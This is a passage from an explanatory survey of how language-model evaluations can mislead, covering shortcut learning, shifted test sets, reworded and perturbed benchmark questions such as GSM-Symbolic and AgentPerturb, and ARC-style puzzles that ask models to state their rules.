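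This is partly because the datasets share shortcuts. Models that Štefánik and colleagues trained on TriviaQA or SearchQA lost about 15–16% of their accuracy on SQuAD questions that the shortcuts could not solve, while a model trained on SQuAD lost about 3%. Yet TriviaQA was the best test set, so a dataset that teaches a shortcut can still be good for exposing it. The researchers could not identify what makes a dataset good for both training and testing, and they covered only shortcuts that were already known.

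### Whether test sets agree with one another

If passing a shifted test reflected a general capacity for inference, a model that improved on one such test should tend to improve on others. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, trained OPT and OLMo2 language models on 128 examples from SNLI or MNLI. They measured each model's accuracy repeatedly during training, both on the dataset its training examples came from and on seven other NLI test sets, including HANS and ANLI.

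As a model learns the task, its accuracy tends to rise on all these test sets. Boglioni and colleagues therefore removed the part of each score that could be predicted from ordinary accuracy, as is done when calculating effective robustness, and correlated the remainders between pairs of test sets.

Correlations between test sets followed no general pattern. Two sets could have a strong positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another, and larger models did not agree more. The finished models also scored unevenly across test sets. The largest OPT model, trained on SNLI, scored 86.0% on MNLI, 58.8% on HANS and 49.7% on PAWS, where guessing would score 50%. Testing it only on MNLI would have suggested that it generalised well.

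The missing correlations are weaker evidence than these uneven scores. When a model scores near 50% throughout training, as the OPT models did on PAWS, most of the variation is noise, which does not correlate with anything. The researchers also could not rule out that the models had already been exposed to some of the test sets. Even with these limits, one shifted test set is too few to support a claim about inference in general.

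### Methods fitted to a known shift

Even a test that reverses a shortcut can lose its value once developers know how it works. VQA-CP is a benchmark of questions about pictures, split so that the common answers differ between training and test. For example, if most training questions that begin a certain way have the answer "yes", most test questions that begin the same way have the answer "no". A model that ignores the picture and gives the answer most common in training will do badly.

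Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) point out in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* that a model can pass an out-of-distribution test by favouring answers that were rare in training. They built a program that does this without looking at the pictures. It identifies the type of question from the first few words, then draws an answer at random, favouring the rarer ones.

| Method | Yes/no questions, shifted test | Yes/no questions like those in training |
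|---|---|---|
| Standard trained model | 43.0% | 79.5% |
| The same model with its favourite answer forbidden | 82.4% | 44.1% |
| Random guesses, reversed | 83.3% | 55.4% |

The best published method in their comparison scored 72.8% on the shifted yes/no questions, lower than random guessing in reverse. Most published methods relied in some way on knowing how the benchmark's makers had divided the data. Many developers had also chosen their settings using the test set, because the benchmark has no separate set for choosing them. This can fit a method to the reversal even if nobody intended it.

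The usual check did not reveal the problem. To check whether a method still worked on ordinary questions, developers retrained it on another dataset, VQA v2, in which "yes" and "no" are about equally common. This dataset gave the model no strong tendency to reverse, so it behaved normally. Teney and colleagues recommend testing the same trained model on both kinds of question, which exposes the trade-off in the table.

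They also recommend judging methods on questions with answers other than "yes", "no" or a number. These questions have over a thousand possible answers, so reversing a habit barely helps. The reversed guesser got 0.02% of them right, while the standard model got 44.0%.

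## Rewritten benchmark questions for large language models

A language model can score well on a popular benchmark because it has memorised the questions or learned the usual way of answering similar-looking ones. To rule out these explanations, researchers rewrite questions such as "Ann has 3 boxes of 4 pens. How many pens does she have?"

| Rewriting | Example | Correct answer | What no longer helps |
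|---|---|---|---|
| New wording | "Each of Ann's 3 boxes holds 4 pens. How many pens is that?" | 12 | Recognising the exact text |
| New content | "Ravi has 7 trays of 6 eggs. How many eggs does he have?" | 42 | Remembering the answer |
| New rules | "Ann has 3 boxes of 4 pens. Write the number of pens in base eight." | 14 | Following the usual procedure |

Rewording a question is the least demanding test, because a model can still match it to the original and reproduce a memorised answer. Changing the question's rules prevents more shortcuts but can also make the task harder, so a failure has more possible explanations.

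### New wording and mastery

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found a close link between accuracy and output consistency, mainly by testing changes to wording and format. They tested nine open models on six datasets, which ranged from film reviews to graduate-level science. They infer that robustness comes with mastery, so a question that is easy for a model stays easy however someone phrases it.

Published results on questions about tables show a similar pattern. On an easy dataset, most models scored 80–90% and had robustness scores of about 75%. On a harder dataset about financial reports, both figures were much lower. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which come from different companies, each scored 43%, with robustness scores of 56% and 57%.

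Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in output consistency across the 54 combinations of model and dataset. The datasets ranged from very easy to very hard, so this trend is weak evidence of how far two models can differ on the same dataset. If consistency had a standard deviation of 25 points across those combinations, the unexplained 7.6% of the variance would correspond to typical deviations of about 7 points from the trend, and some would be much larger. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b differed by 6 points in accuracy and 40 points in consistency.

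The study also used only 100 questions per dataset, made only light changes to them and tested no closed models. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues doubt that contamination explains the results, because the models did not do better on any one version of a question. But a model that recognised a memorised question despite light rewording would show the same pattern.

### Equal scores, unequal losses

Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPerturb*, found much larger differences between models with similar scores. They tested ten models as agents on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks: APEX-Agents, which has tasks from banking, consulting and corporate law, and Toolathlon, which has tasks that require several software tools. Each alteration affected either the user's request, the written procedures, the information carried over from earlier steps, or the descriptions of the tools. It removed something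 useful, added something irrelevant, or replaced something true with something false. Each model attempted every task once with each of the 12 resulting kinds of alteration.

The table shows six of the models on APEX-Agents. Relative loss is the share of the original score that the model lost.

| Model | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 | 46.6% |
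| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5 | 80.6 | 5.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 | 80.3 | 4.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 68.2 | 15.8% |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 64.0 | 54.1 | 15.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 64.0 | 36.4 | 43.1% |

Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max had the same score on the original tasks, but Qwen's score fell almost three times as much. The model with the best original score lost the most. A model's relative loss on APEX-Agents barely predicted its loss on Toolathlon.

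A score of 64% on 25 tasks has a margin of error of about 19 points, so Hunyuan and Qwen may not be equally good at such tasks in general. Sampling error is less likely to explain the 33-point gap between the two DeepSeek models, which attempted the same tasks.

These results are compatible with those of Ashury-Tahan and colleagues, partly because the alterations differ. Replacing spaces with tabs leaves a question as answerable as before. When Xu, Han and colleagues removed a figure that the agent needed, the agent could succeed only by noticing that it was missing and asking for it. When they gave the agent a false description of a tool, it had to find out that the description was wrong. An agent can master the original task without habitually checking what it is told. In 30 cases where DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded on the original task and failed on the altered one, it rarely questioned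 the altered information.

The two studies also make different comparisons. Even with a strong trend from hard datasets to easy ones, two models with the same score on one dataset can differ widely in robustness, as the gpt-oss models did. A developer choosing between such models would have to test their robustness directly.

### What a score assumes

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, argue that a benchmark score is an inference about a model, not a direct measurement, and that the inference depends on assumptions that evaluators rarely state. Reporting average accuracy usually amounts to assuming that

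observed score = true score + random error

where the errors average out to zero. For language models, Jo and Wilson add a term for the wording:

observed score = true score + effect of the wording + random error

Averaging out the effect of wording requires testing the whole range of natural ways to ask a question, but a benchmark normally has only one wording per question. Suppose a model correctly answers 95% of questions in the benchmark's style and 80% of the same questions in other natural wordings. A benchmark with ten times as many questions in the same style would estimate the 95% more precisely but would not reveal the lower accuracy on other wordings.

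Psychologists who design tests have other theories of what a score means. Item response theory accounts for how difficult each question is and how well it separates strong from weak test-takers, so two language models with the same accuracy can get different estimates of ability. Cognitive diagnostic models treat ability as a set of skills that a test-taker either has or lacks. For example, solving 3 + 4 − 1 requires two skills, addition and subtraction. Each question has a slip probability, the chance that a test-taker with the required skills gets it wrong, and a guess probability, the chance that one without them gets it right, by luck or by a shortcut.

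In these terms, the ordinary test in the earlier Bayesian example had a guess probability of 0.90, so passing it was weak evidence. Jo and Wilson want evaluators to say which theory they are using and why, but do not recommend one theory for every purpose.

### New names and numbers

The best-known test with new content is GSM-Symbolic. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, started from GSM8K, a benchmark of word problems for schoolchildren. One problem asks for the price of a 60-minute phone call that costs 60 cents a minute for the first ten minutes and 50 cents a minute after that. They built the new test in three steps:

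1. Choose 100 problems and replace the names and numbers in each with blanks.
2. Set a range for each blank, with conditions such as that the answer must be a whole number.
3. Fill in the blanks at random 50 times, which gives 50 sets of 100 problems.

They also made harder versions with extra clauses, such as a third price and a discount on large bills, and a version with an irrelevant clause. The table gives accuracy for five of the 25 models, all from 2024 or earlier.

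| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% | 8.9% | 11.2% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 28.3% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were probably imitating solution steps from their training data rather than reasoning. They cited the lower scores on new problems and the variation between the 50 sets. Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. The extra clauses are weaker evidence, since they make a problem harder for anyone, and o1-preview handled them without difficulty.

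### Doubts about the drop

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, reanalysed the published figures. They argue that the variation between sets is unsurprising, because a model that reasons correctly can still make arithmetic mistakes. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each of 100 independent problems, its score has a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 sets will typically be about 18 points apart. Gemma2-9b's best and worst sets were just over 12 points apart.

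They then tested whether each model's drop was statistically significant. Of the 25 models, three did significantly worse on the new problems, one did significantly better, and the rest showed no significant difference. Across all the models, they found weak evidence of a general decline.

The new problems also had larger numbers. One original problem is about 62 toys, but its template draws the total from between 100 and 500. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all the sums in this problem right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% with numbers closer to the original. That 4.5-point gap is almost as large as the model's actual 5.9-point drop across all the problems.

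Mirzadeh and colleagues replied to their critics in a later version of their paper. Their own test found significant drops for most models, but it treated the score on the 100 original problems as exact. They concede that the results are not significant under the critics' assumptions, and say that extensive statistical testing would add little to their main point.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models and analysed the results with a statistical method that allows some problems to be harder than others. Eight models showed a significant change when tested one at a time, and the larger numbers accounted for half of these changes. They also tried four other formats for the worked examples in the prompt, two of which had the model write a short program instead of doing the sums itself. For five of the eight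 models, the change was no longer significant in any of these formats. The measured effect of new content depended partly on how the prompt was written.

A non-significant result does not prove that a model was unaffected. With only 100 original problems, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 8 points, so these tests could easily miss a five-point drop. Still, the figures do not support the claim that models in general lost a large part of their ability when the names and numbers changed. GPT-4o, among the strongest models tested, showed almost no drop.

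### Irrelevant clauses

These criticisms do not apply to the version with an irrelevant clause. Ivanova and colleagues found that all 25 models did significantly worse on it. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

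Adding a clause preserves a problem's meaning only if the clause really is irrelevant. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) reports an experiment on this point. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their problems with irrelevant clauses, so the experimenters had Claude Opus 4.6 write new clauses for 945 problems and used GPT-5.5 to reject any that a reasonable solver might take into account. Only 117 were accepted, including one about a discount for purchases larger than the one in the problem. The rejected clauses included one saying that some baskets in a basketball game had later been reclassified as worth two points instead of three.

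On the unfiltered problems, accuracy fell by about as much as in the original paper. On the 117 filtered ones, it fell by 0 to 2 points for GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and no drop was statistically significant. GPT-4o was also in the original study, so the smaller drop probably comes from the choice of clauses, not from progress between 2024 and 2026.

The filter is a weak point because it relied on a model's judgement. If language models share a tendency to use every number they are given, GPT-5.5 might have labelled a clause ambiguous for the same reason that the clause misled other models. Claude Opus 4.6 also judged the clauses, and the two models often disagreed about which to keep. With 117 problems, the margin of error around a high score is about four points. A better check would be to give people the unfiltered problems and see how often they use the extra clause.

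Ambiguity cannot explain every failure in the original 2024 study. One problem gave the current prices of school supplies, asked how much Liam should pay now, and mentioned that prices had been 10% lower last year. The clause about last year was irrelevant on any sensible reading, but o1-preview worked out last year's price. The newer experiment, however, gives no evidence that an unambiguously irrelevant clause still causes a large drop in accuracy.

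### Invented alphabets

Letter-string analogies let researchers change the rules themselves. A typical problem is "If abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" The answer is pqrt, because the last letter moves forward one place in the alphabet. In 2023, Taylor Webb and colleagues reported that GPT-3 did better than people on most of four sets of analogy problems, one of which consisted of letter strings.

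Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then gave GPT-3 and later GPT models the same kind of problem with an invented alphabet. If the alphabet begins a, d, c, b, e and adc changes to adb, then dcb should change to dce. In other versions, symbols such as % and & replaced letters. Mitchell recounts in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* that people solved these problems about as well as the original ones, while the GPT models did substantially worse.

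The result is consistent with the models having depended on the familiar alphabet. But solving problems in an invented alphabet also requires finding a letter's place in an unfamiliar list, and a model could understand the analogy and still fail at that. Webb and colleagues made a similar objection in a reply, and reported that GPT-4 could solve such problems when it could write and run code. An experimenter could separate the two skills by asking only for the next letter in the invented alphabet.

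A newer model shows a related weakness on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Models usually receive the grids as text, with a digit for each colour. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, replaced the ten digits with ten symbols, so that 3 became @, for example. This should make no difference to a solver who treats the digits as arbitrary names for colours. They ran GPT-5.2 twice on each version:

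| Puzzles | With digits | With symbols |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 77.2% and 80.8% | 63.2% and 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (harder) | 22.5% and 23.5% | 16.8% and 13.5% |

When symbols replaced the digits, GPT-5.2 lost about a sixth of its accuracy on the easier puzzles and a third on the harder ones. Beger and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and suggest that training on ARC puzzles had fitted the model to the digits. The symbols may also be tokenized differently, which would make the grids harder to read for reasons unrelated to the puzzles. The model still solved about 65% of the easier puzzles with symbols, so most of its success there did not depend on the digits.

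### Asking for the rule

Two rules can give the same grid, so a correct answer does not show which one a model used. Beger and colleagues therefore asked models to state their rule as well, using ConceptARC, a set of simpler puzzles about 16 concepts such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023), which introduced these puzzles, reported that people did far better than any program tested.

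The researchers classed each stated rule as intended, unintended or incorrect. Intended rules captured the idea the puzzle's designers had in mind, unintended rules fitted all the examples in some other way, and incorrect rules did not fit them. In one puzzle, the solver had to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead sorted the objects by size, used their colour codes to break ties, and removed the first two. This rule fitted the examples but gave the wrong grid for the test.

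| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule, when the grid was correct |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% |
| People | 73% | 91.1% |

The model o3 was slightly more accurate than people, but it gave an unintended or incorrect rule for 27% of its correct grids, compared with 9% for people. Beger and colleagues conclude that judging the models by accuracy alone overestimated their capacity for humanlike abstraction.

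The human figure of 91% is less certain than it looks, because it leaves out the 19% of people's correct answers whose rule the researchers could not classify. If none of those answers used the intended rule, the figure would be 74%, about the same as for o3. People also saw coloured pictures, so they could not have based a rule on code numbers. They might have used some of the same rules if they had received rows of digits.

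A stated rule is also only indirect evidence of how a model found its answer. In the cases the researchers checked, the grid matched the rule more than 90% of the time, so the models did not invent the rules afterwards without regard to the answer. But when the researchers ran each model three times on 48 puzzles, the rule fell into the same group all three times for only slightly over half of the puzzles. A model may therefore have no fixed strategy for a given puzzle.

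An unintended rule might work on every grid that the designers would accept, in which case it is not a shortcut in the sense used here. Rules based on the numbers that stand for colours are clearer examples of shortcuts. For a puzzle about the colour in the middle of a row, Claude found the values that appeared least often and chose the second smallest. This gave the right answer, but it could have failed if the colours had been numbered differently.

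### When accuracy understates ability

When the models received pictures instead of digits, accuracy fell sharply, and the stated rules pointed the other way.

| Model | Correct grids from pictures | Intended rule from pictures |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.9% | 14.4% |

All three models found the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. They often misjudged the size of the grid, which has little to do with understanding "inside" or "above". Similarly, the infants may have known that the hidden toy was there but been unable to carry out the search. Gemini produced the right grid for about one puzzle in seventeen but stated the intended rule for almost one in four, so accuracy alone would understate how often it found the rule.

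*Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) had already reported poor results with pictures: a version of GPT-4 that could see them did substantially worse on ConceptARC than the text-only version. The models in the table date from 2025, so their scores do not show how well models of late 2026 read such grids.

### Ten tests of one rule

Another way to find out whether a model has the right rule is to test it on more grids. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates new puzzles about the 16 concepts. Their set has 1,600 puzzles, each with three examples and ten test grids, and they checked every puzzle by hand. A wrong rule that happens to give the right answer on one grid should fail on some of the others.

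Mondorf and colleagues tested eight open reasoning models. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the test grids right. It solved at least one of the ten grids for 93% of the puzzles, but all ten for only 23%. The researchers conclude that the models struggle to apply a rule consistently.

Some of these failures could be slips. A model that had the right rule but made a mistake on one grid in twenty would solve all ten only 60% of the time. If Qwen had the same 63.5% chance on every grid, however, it would solve all ten for about 1% of the puzzles, which does not fit the results. It was therefore much more reliable on some puzzles than on others, and seems to have had a working rule for at least a substantial minority of them.

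The results also varied by concept. Qwen got 83% of the grids right for puzzles about the centre of something, but only 36% for "same or different" and 33% for counting. The eight models averaged 54% on the original ConceptARC and 31% on the new puzzles. Contamination may explain part of the gap, because the original puzzles have been public since 2023, but the new ones may also be harder. For example, the answer to many of the original counting puzzles is a simple bar, while the new ones require coloured stripes on top of the original picture. The study did not test closed models or people.

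Three examples may also be too few to identify the right rule. Mondorf and colleagues trained a small network with 18 million parameters on the examples from all the puzzles. It solved all ten test grids for 2% of the puzzles when trained on three examples per puzzle, and for 58%, far more than Qwen, when trained on 24. The comparison with Qwen is unequal because the small network had trained on these puzzles and had eight times as many examples. But the small network's improvement suggests that many of its earlier errors came from partial rules that happened to fit the first three examples.

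To see what Qwen had picked up from the examples, the researchers looked at its internal activity just after it had read them. Puzzles that required the same action, such as recolouring or moving an object, produced more similar activity than puzzles that required different actions 73% of the time, where chance would give 50%. For puzzles about the same concept, such as inside and outside, the figure was 65%. Similar-looking grids did not explain much of the grouping by action. The model thus represented something that puzzles with different rules and layouts had in common, though this was closer to the action required than to the concept. The researchers have not yet altered this activity to see whether the answers change, so it is unknown whether the model uses it to solve the puzzles.
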